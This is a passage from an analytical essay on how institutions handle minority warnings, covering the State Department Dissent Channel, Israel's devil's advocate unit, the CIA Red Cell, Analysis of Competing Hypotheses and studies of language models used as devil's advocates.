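The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), the chapter of its Foreign Affairs Manual that sets out the procedure, limited the channel to US citizens who worked for the department, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) or two smaller agencies. Contractors, retirees and foreign citizens could not use it. Excluding foreign citizens matters because many locally employed staff know their own country better than the Americans they work for. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) counted 50,400 locally employed staff at US posts, twice the number of American diplomats and civil servants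 together.

A dissent message must concern "substantive foreign policy", and its writer must have been unable to communicate the view fully and in time by ordinary means. Complaints about lawbreaking go to the inspector general, and most complaints about management don't qualify. Carrie Muntean, a senior diplomat who wanted to change how the department treats its staff, told The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that the channel "exists only for policy concerns".

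A dissenter doesn't need to show the message to a supervisor. If she gives it to her ambassador, the embassy must send it on promptly, even if the ambassador disagrees. The Policy Planning Staff immediately copies it to the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary, the Under Secretary for Political Affairs, the department's Executive Secretary and the chair of the Open Forum. The staff's director must acknowledge the message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days.

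Dissent Channel messages are confidential but not anonymous, since the standard format begins with the author's name. Officials who retaliate, or who reveal the author's identity to people not entitled to know it, face discipline. Supervisors may not hold a dissent against its author in a performance evaluation.

The main promises still stood in 2026. The State Department's *Post Organization* (2026) states that staff abroad may dissent, through the channel or otherwise, "without fear of pressure or penalty", and refers them to the same chapter of the manual. The department's *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026), revised that September, requires a review before employees publish their views on current policy, but not before they send a dissent message. The reply deadline also seems to have lasted, since press reports in 2025 still gave it as 30 to 60 days.

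Even so, protection from reprisal may have weakened. According to *At the Breaking Point* (2025), a report by the diplomats' union, AFSA, the department has begun rating employees on their "fidelity" to the administration. The 1998 rule bars supervisors from citing a dissent message in an evaluation, but a supervisor could give its author a low fidelity rating without mentioning the message. Of the more than 2,100 diplomats who answered the union's survey, 77% called the new category a moderate or major concern. They were all union members who chose to respond, so they may not represent the whole service.

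### Nine messages a year

Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's retired files. They averaged almost nine a year from 1972 to 2017, with a record of 33 in 1977. The department had about 25,000 American employees in 2017, so nine messages would be one a year for every 2,800 people. The count fits either of two explanations for low use that the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, heard when it reviewed several agencies' channels in *Stifling Dissent*. Some employees feared retaliation or thought the channels a waste of time, while former senior officials suggested that people were comfortable disagreeing in less formal ways.

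Few Dissent Channel messages are known to have affected policy. In a 2013 message, David Holmes argued that the department had divided responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan in a confusing way. According to the citation for an award he later received, his message led the department's leaders to reassess their approach. The Congressional Research Service mentions a 1992 message on Bosnia that some people credit with helping to bring about the Dayton peace accords. But the accords came three years later, after many other pressures for a settlement, so it is hard to judge how much the message contributed.

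Berndt and Holzer say that recent messages have led to new policies, but the messages are classified, so outsiders can't check this. The public record may also overrepresent failures. The messages that leak tend to be about the most contentious policies, which a single memo is least likely to change. A diplomat who gets a visa rule improved has no reason to go to the press.

The department publishes no figures on how many dissenters received a reply, how long replies took or whether they addressed the dissenters' arguments. POGO found that replies commonly failed to engage with the dissent, and several former employees said that recent ones might simply restate existing policy. Joseph Cassidy, who challenged the embassy's political strategy in Iraq about five years after the invasion, doesn't recall getting a formal response. Long afterwards, he heard informally that his message had merit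 but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

Investigators have confirmed retaliation in a few cases, and those responsible faced mild consequences. In 1978 a grievance board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Australia who had been pushed into retirement. The board removed several poor ratings from Purcell's file, and the ambassador kept his post for three more years. In the 1990s the inspector general found that the ambassador to Ireland, Jean Kennedy Smith, had punished two subordinates who used the channel to oppose a visa for the leader of Sinn Féin. She received a formal reprimand and kept her job. The inspector general did not substantiate two later allegations, from 2014 and 2015.

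### The Blood telegram, 1971

In March 1971 Pakistan's army began killing large numbers of Bengalis in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dacca, sent several cables asking Washington to condemn the killings. On 6 April members of his staff sent a formal dissent calling on the United States to act "to salvage our nation's position as a moral leader". Blood added a note endorsing it.

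This April 1971 message was the first test of the right to dissent, which was then six weeks old. Many accounts call it the first Dissent Channel message, but the formal channel didn't exist for another year. At the time, no office had a duty to distribute or answer it.

Nixon did not change his policy. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, was using Pakistan's government as a go-between in secret contacts with China, and neither Blood nor Secretary Rogers knew this. Kissinger said that Rogers thought it "outrageous" for diplomats to write petitions instead of reports. The administration recalled Blood, and his career never recovered.

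The telegram also predicted that a new country would emerge, and Bangladesh became independent that December. Better evidence of the killings would probably have made little difference, because the White House had a reason to support Pakistan even if Blood's reports were true. A formal channel would have entitled the dissenters to a reply, but an honest reply would have had to reveal the contacts with China.

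### Syria, 2016

In 2016, 51 diplomats used the Dissent Channel to call for "a more militarily assertive U.S. role" in Syria's civil war. A draft of their message leaked to the press. Secretary of State John Kerry met several of the diplomats and discussed their concerns. POGO describes this as an apparent exception to normal practice. Press reports at the time suggested that he sympathised with them.

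The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the message shifted policy. The dissenters had reached the official the channel is meant to reach, and he may have agreed with them. But the decision to use force belonged to President Obama, and the channel gave them no right to an answer from him.

### Kabul, July 2021

Of these cases, the Kabul message most resembles the warnings of attack in earlier sections, because it included a forecast that could soon be checked. On 13 July 2021, as American troops were leaving Afghanistan, about two dozen diplomats at the embassy warned that the Taliban could take Kabul soon after the withdrawal. They urged the department to begin an airlift and to describe Taliban atrocities in firm language, according to NBC Bay Area's *Diplomats Urged State Dept. to Begin Evacuations From Afghanistan Last Month* (2021). The Taliban took the city on 15 August.

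An internal email published by ACLJ, a conservative legal group, shows that two deputy secretaries and an under secretary received the message the same day. The email's sender asked them whether they wanted to give "initial guidance to shape our response". Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, later told the Senate that he had factored what he read into his thinking and actions.

The message apparently never left the State Department. The American Prospect, citing three sources, reported that it did not reach the White House or the National Security Council, which was coordinating the withdrawal. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, reportedly learned of it from a newspaper a month later. Under the 1998 rules it would not have gone to him, since everyone on the distribution list works in the foreign affairs agencies, but Blinken could still have told him what was in it.

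The Policy Planning Staff's deadline for replies was also far too late for a warning like this. Thirty working days from 13 July ended on 24 August, nine days after Kabul fell. Sixty ended in October, weeks after the last American troops left.

The department replied to the message, but neither document is public. The House Foreign Affairs Committee subpoenaed both, and its Republican chairman, Michael McCaul, threatened to hold Blinken in contempt. In May 2023 the department let McCaul and the committee's senior Democrat read them. McCaul (2023) wrote afterwards that the dissenters had predicted events with remarkable accuracy. But he was a leading critic of the withdrawal, and nobody outside government can compare the forecast with what happened or see which recommendations the department accepted.

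### The message against dismantling USAID, 2025

After the Trump administration began to dismantle USAID in early 2025, more than 700 diplomats and civil servants signed a dissent message to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, according to The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable Urging Rubio to Stop Killing USAID*. They asked him to stop closing the agency, restore foreign aid and halt the layoffs. They also claimed that the freeze on aid had already caused irreparable harm to millions of people.

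The administration went on to dismantle the agency. The Foreign Service Journal's *Honoring Excellence and Constructive Dissent* (2026) names ten officers who submitted the message in March 2025 and received an award for it from the diplomats' union. It credits them with prompting congressional inquiries. One of the ten, Eric Burkett, was proud to have taken a stand "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been".

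Another, Andrea Capellán, said that Secretary of State Rubio had publicly denied the cable's existence. Her published remark doesn't include the date or wording of his denial, which may have come before the cable arrived. The Bulwark reported on the cable while its organisers were still collecting signatures, and Rubio could truthfully have said then that he hadn't received one. If he denied it after it arrived, the authors could do little to correct him. The department should have sent them an acknowledgment within two working days, but the channel's confidentiality discourages authors from publishing it.

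### Can a guaranteed reply absorb dissent?

Hannah Gurman, who wrote a book on dissent in the department, argues that the channel let officials formally encourage dissent while "deflating the most serious threat" from dissenters, which was that they would reject the policy in public. On this view, a reply makes the dissenter feel heard while the policy continues. The Foreign Service Journal (2011) similarly charges that the Nixon administration publicly overstated how much influence the channel gave ordinary diplomats.

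Thomas Boyatt's experience supports Gurman. He led the department's work on Cyprus in 1974, when a Greek-led coup prompted a Turkish invasion, and wrote a dissent arguing that a better policy could have prevented the disaster. He decided not to leak it to Congress or the press because he thought that would turn management against his dissent and later ones. After retiring, he wrote that the decision had "haunted" him.

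But the channel doesn't always keep dissenters in their jobs or their messages private. Three diplomats who used it to oppose the Iraq war in 2003 also resigned. The messages on Syria and USAID leaked, as did a 2017 message, signed by about 1,000 people, against President Trump's travel ban. Trump's spokesman said the signers "should either get with the program or they can go". Kopp argues that a message with so many signatures is bound to leak and become a public political statement, which makes it harder for officials to trust the next confidential message.

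Defenders of the channel point out that it takes an argument to the top without anyone editing it. In 1994 Wayne Merry, a diplomat in Moscow, wrote a long critique of American policy towards Russia. According to the National Security Archive's *The Long Telegram of the 1990s*, objections from the Treasury kept him from getting it cleared for distribution across the government, so he sent it as a dissent. His argument went through unedited, but it reached far fewer readers than he had wanted.

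The channel also creates a record, though mostly for historians. The department refused to give Merry a copy of his message, and the National Security Archive, a research group, had to sue for its release. When a House committee subpoenaed Boyatt's memo in 1975, Kissinger persuaded the committee to accept a text that mixed Boyatt's words with other material. The original took more than 30 years to become public. Officials have little reason to answer dissent carefully when the record stays closed for decades.

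The channel seems good at getting a message read but poor at getting it properly answered. The officials who help shape a reply are often responsible for the policy the message disputes, and its author cannot appeal. The department could publish the number of messages each year, the time taken to reply and the share that led to any change, all without identifying authors. Those figures would help settle the argument over what the channel achieves.

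### What would work for a warning about facts?

Diplomats were using the channel for factual disputes by the 1970s. *Dissent Message*, sent from the embassy in Belgrade that decade, complained of "a consistent distortion" in reporting from Vietnam. Several of the channel's rules would suit an intelligence analyst with a warning. She could send it without her manager's approval, it would have to go to named officials, and she would have proof within two days that it had arrived. These rules don't depend on whether the dispute is about policy or facts.

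Other Dissent Channel rules would work badly for analysts' minority warnings. The channel is a last resort for views that are "well-grounded and well-argued", and one former diplomat called it a "nuclear option". Cassidy advised a colleague to use it only for "the issue of her career". An analyst who thinks she recognises a voice on a recording has reason to ask for a quick check, but hardly a strong enough case to risk her career on.

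A reply to a warning would also need different contents from a reply to a policy objection. The department can answer a policy objection by saying that it has considered the view and the policy stands, since choosing the policy is the Secretary's job. That reply would not address a warning that Kabul is about to fall. In a useful reply, the department would state which of the evidence it doubts, what it expects to happen instead, and what observation would change its mind. A duty merely to reply would have added nothing in V.'s case, because the officer who called her scenario "completely imaginary" before the attack of 7 October 2023 did reply to her.

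The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants, gives dissenting employees more than a reply. An employee who disputes a technical decision gets a panel of at least three people, where possible from outside the chains of command involved. One member is supposed to come from a list the employee proposes. The panel agrees on a summary of the issues with everyone involved, interviews staff and reads documents. It then reports to a senior official, who makes a decision that the employee can appeal. POGO considers such procedures much more likely to produce identifiable changes than the State Department's, which only obliges leaders to hear the dissent.

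Most cases under the commission's procedure between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, against a target of 120, and in one survey every dissenter who responded reported at least some negative consequences. The procedure suits a disputed safety calculation for a reactor that will run for decades. But a warning of an attack next week needs a check within hours, and the panel could review the decision later.

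Signatures also mean something different in a factual dispute. The 700 names on a message about USAID show how widely its staff opposed the policy. But if 700 people signed a warning about a recording that only one of them had heard, the extra signatures would not make the warning more likely to be true. The two dozen signatures from Kabul were more informative because the signers were living in the city, although many of them had probably read the same reports.

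The channel also receives few enough messages that the State Department can keep its promises to dissenters. If a careful reply takes one person two weeks, nine replies a year take 18 weeks of work, but 900 would keep about 39 people busy full-time. An agency that promised a full reply to every low-confidence warning would soon be sending form letters, so it would have to reserve full replies for warnings that a quick check did not settle.

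## Do red teams and devil's advocates keep warnings alive?

The Dissent Channel depends on a diplomat deciding to write. Some agencies go further and assign people to disagree, so that somebody argues the unpopular case even if nobody believes it.

In the example of the ten analysts, a manager has several ways to get the case for an attack argued. She could ask one of the nine who answered 1% to be a devil's advocate and argue that the message does refer to an attack. His colleagues might find gaps in their reasoning when they had to answer him. She could also send the message to a red team, a group outside the office, which might ask how al-Qa'ida's members would talk on the eve of an attack. The red team's members don't work for her, so they risk less by disagreeing. Or she could have all ten analysts use a structured analytic technique, a fixed procedure that makes them list an attack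 as one possibility and compare it with the evidence.

The tenth analyst, who answered 40%, already disagrees sincerely, and she may have noticed something that a colleague assigned to disagree would never think of. Assigning a critic helps most when people have doubts they don't voice, and less when one person has the crucial evidence and someone else is the critic.

### Israel's "on the contrary" unit

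After the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence set up a small unit to argue against its own assessments. Its nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "on the contrary, the opposite is likely".

Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of research in military intelligence, wrote in 2007 that the unit employed experienced officers whom other analysts respected. The officers criticised other departments' papers and wrote their own, including some on dangers that the defence establishment thought unlikely. Their memos went directly to the head of military intelligence and to all the major decision-makers. But by the time of the Hamas attack, the unit had shrunk to a handful of staff, according to *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief.

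The unit's head used this access in September 2023. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a Channel 12 report on a letter he wrote that December. He said he had written notes on 21 and 26 September challenging the belief that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza, and that the notes had gone to all the decision-makers in the army and political leadership. He made the same case at military intelligence's annual strategic assessment on 26 September, and the next day at a weekly debate in front of the head of military intelligence.

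He argued that Hamas would "soon launch a confrontation with Israel" because the region was changing to its disadvantage. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, showed signs of recovery. According to the Cipher Brief's piece, senior officials ignored both notes.

The unit's head had a recognised right to disagree, a wide readership and a place in meetings, all of which V., the Unit 8200 specialist, lacked. The army was still unprepared on 7 October, so access to senior leaders was evidently not enough.

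His warning was also less specific than it looks now. "Confrontation" could have meant rocket fire, which Israel had faced many times, and the published extracts give no place or method. The Cipher Brief's piece says he predicted "an attack", which makes the forecast sound closer to what happened. He also described his notes two months after the war began, when he had a strong reason to stress how clear they had been. The army can check his account against the notes, though.

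The extracts rest on regional politics and don't mention Hamas's exercises. V. had evidence of what Hamas was rehearsing, and he had a reason why it might act soon. A commander who considered both would have had a much stronger case than either made alone. A devil's advocate could do a lot of good by looking for people like V. and using their evidence, instead of building a contrary argument from scratch.

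The devil's advocate unit lasted longer than most of the reforms proposed after 1973. Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, describes how the Agranat Commission wanted rival centres of analysis outside the army, including a stronger research unit at the foreign ministry and an intelligence adviser to the prime minister. Most of this never became permanent, which Roll blames on resistance from military intelligence and a lack of interest among politicians. The devil's advocate unit threatened military intelligence much less, which may be why it survived. Military intelligence still wrote the leading national assessment, and it employed its own critic.

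### From a rejected proposal to the CIA's Red Cell

American officials considered a similar unit after the same war, which had surprised them too. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) traces what became of the idea. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wanted an "automatic challenge" to the consensus, and his staff spent most of 1974 studying how to provide one.

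Most of the managers interviewed for the study opposed a permanent devil's advocate. Some said the role pushes a person towards extreme positions, partly because everybody knows he is acting. One senior officer asked what an agency could do with the contrary view except tell policymakers to worry about it. According to the study, the arrangements managers found most acceptable were generally the least likely to have a real impact.

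In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson, who oversaw Colby's staff, proposed a compromise. A devil's advocate would normally be appointed only for a paper that was unusually significant or clearly controversial, or that would do serious damage if wrong. The last condition fits the earlier calculation about rare threats. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal.

Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, CIA director George Tenet ordered the creation of a standing "red cell" to think unconventionally. Its job was to provoke thought "rather than to provide authoritative assessment". At the launch of his book on red teams, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*, Micah Zenko said the unit began with six or seven people, none of them experts on terrorism. Tenet wanted non-specialists because specialists can be the last to see their subject differently.

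According to an account of the Red Cell's founding reposted on the blog Isegoria, its members included junior and senior CIA analysts, a CIA case officer and an analyst from NSA. Tenet instructed them to "tell me things others don't", and they looked for new ways to put existing intelligence reports together. They wrote three-page memos with titles such as "How Usama Might Try to Sink the US Economy", marked with a distinctive stamp to show that they came from the Red Cell.

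The stamp let the unit speculate freely, because nobody could mistake its memos for the CIA's official view. It also let readers treat a memo as an interesting exercise. Philip Mudd, then a senior counterterrorism official, recalled that he didn't object to the memos but would always ask, "So what exactly do you want me to do with this?" Colby's staff had heard much the same question in 1974. The analyst who thinks she recognises a voice can answer that the recordings should be compared, but an essay on how Osama bin Laden might be thinking usually doesn't point to a specific action.

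The Red Cell's effect on decisions is hard to establish. The Council on Foreign Relations' teaching notes list the unit's alternative analyses before the 2011 raid that killed bin Laden as a success. Officials were not certain he was in the house, so reasons to doubt it were worth hearing, even though he was there. One of two Red Cell memos that leaked in 2010 was about what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. Memos like that can prepare officials for a kind of event they hadn't imagined, but they don't help officials notice a particular report that software has ranked 4,000th.

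### Does it matter whether the critic means it?

Laboratory studies suggest that assigned opposition is better than none. In 1990 Charles Schwenk pooled experiments on business decisions and found that people did better with an expert's recommendation and a devil's advocate's critique than with the recommendation alone. The evidence was less clear for a related method, in which people hear two complete opposing plans.

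In a 1986 experiment, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups of business students work on a company's strategy. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept the group's decision. A manager who judges a method by how staff feel about the meeting will probably drop the one that produces better recommendations.

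Sincere dissent seems to work better still. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real view the group didn't know, one known to believe the assigned position, and one known to disagree with it. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three, including the advocate who believed the assigned position.

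In a companion study, Nemeth and colleagues found that people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for the view they already held. They may have treated the exchange as a debate to win. An agency that assigns a devil's advocate could therefore make the majority more confident.

These experiments counted ideas and solutions but didn't measure whether a group reached the right answer. In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey published a study closer to an analyst's work, with 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies. Groups of three discussed a business decision and then chose what further information to read. Groups whose members really disagreed were less inclined to pick only articles that supported their preference. Assigning a devil's advocate did less to prevent this bias than real disagreement did.

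A dissenter can be useful even when wrong. In 2006 Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring problem in which each member knew different facts about the candidates. Groups that all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began with different favourites found the best candidate more often, even when every favourite was wrong, mainly because they discussed the case more intensively. They did best when one member had favoured the best candidate from the start.

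So an office with a real dissenter would do better to bring her into the discussion than to appoint someone to imitate her. An assigned critic is a reasonable substitute when everyone agrees.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to stop analysts from settling on a favourite explanation and collecting support for it. An analyst using it

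1. lists the possible explanations as the columns of a table and the items of evidence as its rows;
2. marks each item as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation, allowing for how credible the item is;
3. counts the inconsistent marks in each column and ranks the explanation with the fewest as the most likely.

The scoring ignores supporting evidence because the same item can support several explanations. In 1973, the presence of Egyptian troops along the Suez Canal was equally consistent with an exercise and an invasion, so counting it as support for an exercise would not have helped an analyst tell which it was. Heuer borrowed the principle from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it.

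But supporting evidence can be informative when it fits one explanation much better than another. Suppose that the "zero hour" message is about either an attack or a wedding, and that there are two items of evidence. The voice resembles a known planner's, which would happen in 60% of attack cases and 3% of weddings. Nobody has seen the plotters moving money, which would be true in 40% of attack cases and 80% of weddings. Together, if they are independent, the two items multiply the odds of an attack by

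$$\frac{0.60}{0.03}\times\frac{0.40}{0.80}=20\times0.5=10$$

In the table, the voice is consistent with both explanations, since planners also have family weddings. The missing money is inconsistent with an attack. The table therefore counts one item against an attack and none against a wedding, so it favours the wedding, even though the evidence should have made an attack much more likely. The table also only ranks the explanations. "Less likely than a wedding" could mean a 0.1% or a 40% chance of an attack, and an official needs to know whether that chance is above or below 2%.

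Another analyst might mark the voice as inconsistent with a wedding, which would produce a tie. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, point out that the technique leaves each analyst to interpret "consistency". One may judge how probable the evidence is if the explanation is true, while another judges how probable the explanation is given the evidence. Tables that look standardised can therefore hide disagreements about what the marks mean.

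Mandel and Tetlock argue that such techniques spread because influential insiders endorsed them, without evidence that they worked. Heuer doubted that tests were needed. In 2010 he wrote that if an experiment didn't exactly replicate how agencies used his method, he would be inclined to ignore it and "stick with my common sense judgment".

The trial with 50 British analysts described earlier found no gain in accuracy. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) report in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* that 80% of the analysts without the training arranged the evidence in a similar table anyway, while most of those with the training didn't follow the rule about using only inconsistent evidence. The two groups therefore worked in fairly similar ways, which helps explain the result and makes the trial better evidence about the training than about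 strict use of the method.

A separate trial with 191 law students also found little difference between those trained in the technique and those who had only read about bias. Both groups looked mainly for evidence that could clear a suspect. Only about a third of the trained group reported using the table.

Dhami and colleagues then tested the table's layout on 161 staff and students at a British university. Everyone received the same kind of evidence, already marked as consistent or inconsistent with two explanations. Of the people given Heuer's layout, which puts the explanations in columns, 62% chose the answer that suggested they were counting only supporting evidence. So did 67% of those who read the material as text, but only 39% of those whose table put the explanations in rows. Putting the explanations in rows may work better, but the participants were mostly students aged about 20,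 and nobody has yet repeated the experiment.

Their other study suggests that many analysts don't have the problem the technique is meant to correct. Of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, 66% weighed both supporting and contrary evidence, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on contrary evidence, as Heuer recommended. Nearly all of those who used both kinds changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. Only three of the nine who relied on contrary evidence changed theirs, but nine people are too few to prove much.

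The table could still help a lone dissenter in a way these experiments didn't measure. It keeps "attack" on the page as a column even if nine people think it improbable. Heuer suggested that colleagues who disagree could use it to find exactly where they differ. For example, if nine analysts mark the voice as irrelevant and one marks it as decisive, someone may ask whether the nine have heard the recording.

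### Can a language model argue the other side?

A language model can keep raising objections without the career risk that a human dissenter may face. In 2024 Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues tested language models as devil's advocates in groups that were making decisions with advice from another AI program. The four versions they built differed in whether they joined the conversation or only posted objections, and in whether they challenged the program's advice or the majority's opinion. The versions that challenged the advice showed some promise in helping groups follow good advice and reject bad advice. Participants generally didn't find that the devil's advocate added much work. For an office that relies on a triage score, this suggests having the devil's advocate challenge the score.

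In a 2025 study of quieter group members, Soohwan Lee and colleagues put 48 people into 12 groups of three "senior" members and one "junior" member. Every group made decisions with and without a language model that raised counterarguments. People were more satisfied with both the discussion and the outcome when they had the model, and junior members especially benefited. The model seemed to make disagreement feel more normal. But satisfaction is a weak measure for this purpose, as the 1986 experiment showed, and a junior analyst can be happier with a meeting without having changed anyone's mind about an attack.

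The same researchers have also designed a system in which the model presents a minority's views without revealing who holds them. This could protect an analyst who is afraid to disagree, if their reason is a general one. It would work less well for an analyst whose reason is "I know that voice", because colleagues could guess who said it, and removing that detail would remove most of the evidence.

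A model's objections are most useful when people can check them. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had two language models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the human judges couldn't read. One model always had to defend a wrong answer. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time after reading the debates, and 60% of the time without help. The models could quote from the story, and the system marked which quotations were genuine. Intelligence questions are harder because the evidence may not contain the answer, but if a model has to cite particular reports when it objects, officials can check its objections against them.

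Models also invent problems. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained one to find errors in computer code. Reviewers preferred its criticisms to those of paid human experts in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors, but it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did alone, and caught about as many real ones. Current models are much more capable than the ones in these experiments, so the error rates are out of date, but having a person check the objections may still help.

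None of these experiments tested whether a machine's objections can crowd out a person's, but they plausibly could. Suppose a model attaches an objection to each of 1,000 reports a day, and an official has time to read 50 objections, chosen at random. If one analyst has also written an objection, it has about a 5% chance of being read. A manager might also feel that the model's paragraph has already covered the contrary case. At the least, readers need to know which objections come from a person who believes them.

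### Why routine opposition is easy to ignore

Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, raised the main objection with Zenko at the book launch. Once a group calls itself a red team, he said, officials can dismiss its members as "a bunch of gadflies". Zenko conceded that readers get used to the Red Cell and expect it to disagree.

The same thing can happen to a sincere dissenter who gets labeled a devil's advocate. George Ball, the under secretary of state, opposed escalating the Vietnam War in the 1960s. James Thomson, who worked in the White House at the time, wrote in 1968 that colleagues encouraged Ball to become the in-house devil's advocate. They asked him to speak from time to time, everyone felt they had heard the other side, and the escalation continued.

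The earlier method for weighing a lone flag explains why people discount such a critic. An advocate who must object to every assessment does so whether or not there is a threat, so the objection leaves the odds of a threat unchanged. Readers can still learn from the advocate's reasons, but only by reading them. Suppose instead that the advocate can stay silent, and objects to 60% of assessments that overlook a real threat and 20% of sound ones. An objection then triples the odds, raising a 1% chance to about 3%, above the threshold for a check. A unit should therefore be free to choose its targets and to say when it agrees with the majority.

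Defenders of red teams reply that the problem is usually how leaders use them. Zenko's first rule is that the boss must want the criticism. He cites a team of six or seven people at the Federal Aviation Administration, formed in 1995, that repeatedly got weapons and explosives past airport screeners. The team reported its findings, but the agency did little to make the airlines improve. The team had far better evidence than a contrarian essay offers, but no power to make anyone act. Zenko also thinks timing matters. He says the CIA has tried to match Red Cell memos to the president's schedule, because nobody in the White House will read about a problem that isn't on their minds. That makes sense for essays, but not for warnings of a surprise attack, which by definition officials aren't expecting.

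Another reply is to rotate the staff, so that readers don't learn to predict what each critic will say and the critics don't fall into opposing everything. But an analyst who will return to her old office next year has good reason to soften her criticism of it.

Some critics would rather teach everyone to question assumptions. The Cipher Brief's piece argues for training all analysts in structured techniques instead of depending on "lone designated contrarians", and War on the Rocks published a similar proposal for military planners. Zenko doubts that colleagues can question one another's assumptions. In another talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, he noted that officers on a command staff may spend 16 to 20 hours a day together, which makes it very hard for them to challenge each other.

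American experience with warning supports his doubts. In 2011 the director of national intelligence abolished the post of national intelligence officer for warning, on the grounds that all analysts were responsible for warning in their own areas. According to Hanauer and Connell, those analysts receive little or no training in warning.

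## Which design choices keep a lone warning in view, and what do they cost?

Instead of appointing a critic, an agency can change the forms its analysts fill in, the scores they see and the rules for what reaches an official. Radiologists, forecasters and volunteers in experiments have tried several such changes. No public trial has tested them on intelligence analysts handling real warnings.

### Record the first judgment before showing a score

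An analyst who sees that her colleagues estimate 1% may lower her own estimate of 40%. The simplest protection is to have her write down her estimate before she sees anyone else's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of this order with 150 people who judged whether defendants were guilty. They were shown answers from a supposed AI system, which the researchers had written to be right about two cases and wrong about the third. On the third case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the system's answer were accurate, compared with 37% of those who saw its answer first.

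Most of that advantage disappeared once the people who had judged first saw the AI's answer and could confirm or change their judgments. Only 43% of them ended with the right verdict, not significantly better than the 34% among people who had started from the AI's answer. So a program that asks for a first judgment has to keep it and use it when deciding which reports need a check.

Judging first also has a drawback when the software is right. On the other two cases, 35% of the people who judged unaided got both right, compared with 63% of those who had first seen the software's correct answers. Letting analysts revise their estimates after seeing the software's answers would probably recover much of the lost accuracy.

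*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts, too, moved their assessments towards an AI program's output, whether or not this made them more accurate. The effect seemed stronger under time pressure.

Hanea and colleagues describe a fuller procedure, the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). Each expert researches the question and gives an anonymous estimate with reasons. Everyone then sees all the estimates and reasons, discusses them, considers why the opposite might be true, and gives a second anonymous estimate. The researchers normally combine the second estimates, which they consider better than the first. Combining them is sensible for a forecast, but an agency should still check a report if someone's first estimate was high and nobody has answered the reason given for it. Two rounds and a discussion take time, so the protocol would suit only the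 few dozen reports a day that remain after triage.

### Ask what each analyst saw

The form should also ask for the source and the reason behind each estimate. The program could then count nine analysts' estimates based on the same source as a single estimate, and distinguish a colleague who examined the evidence and saw no threat from one who never opened it.

Clever weighting can't replace this information. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The number of independent judges that the panel was worth is

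$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where *k* is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Established weighting methods, even with access to the correct answers, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

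Grouping analysts by source follows from this arithmetic, but nobody has publicly tested it on warnings. Software could fill in part of the record from logs of which reports each analyst opened. The main obstacle is secrecy, since agencies often hide their sources even from one another. If each source had a code number, agencies could see that nine analysts had relied on the same source without learning who it was. But a code that keeps appearing beside the same subject could eventually reveal the source's identity.

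Recording reasons takes a minute or two per flag and helps most when a related report arrives later. The FBI agent's suspicion about flight schools in 2001 would have been easier to connect with a report of a suspicious student if both had been in a searchable file. Munir and colleagues describe annotation projects that already store people's reasons alongside their labels, and Wikibench, a platform where people discuss disputed labels in threads.

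### What to put beside the combined figure

For the ten analysts in the running example, a screen could show "average 4.9%, range 1% to 40%", followed by the most worried analyst's reason, which is that the speaker may be a known planner and nobody has compared the recordings.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people react to visible disagreement. The 348 participants made predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 or whether a defendant would reoffend. They then read advice from one, three or five AI programs, each right 70% of the time, and answered again.

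| What participants did after advice from three AI programs | All three agreed | One dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority (income) | 21% | 60% |
| Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority (reoffending) | 42% | 75% |
| Switched to a correct majority (income) | 90% | 46% |
| Switched to a correct majority (reoffending) | 54% | 31% |

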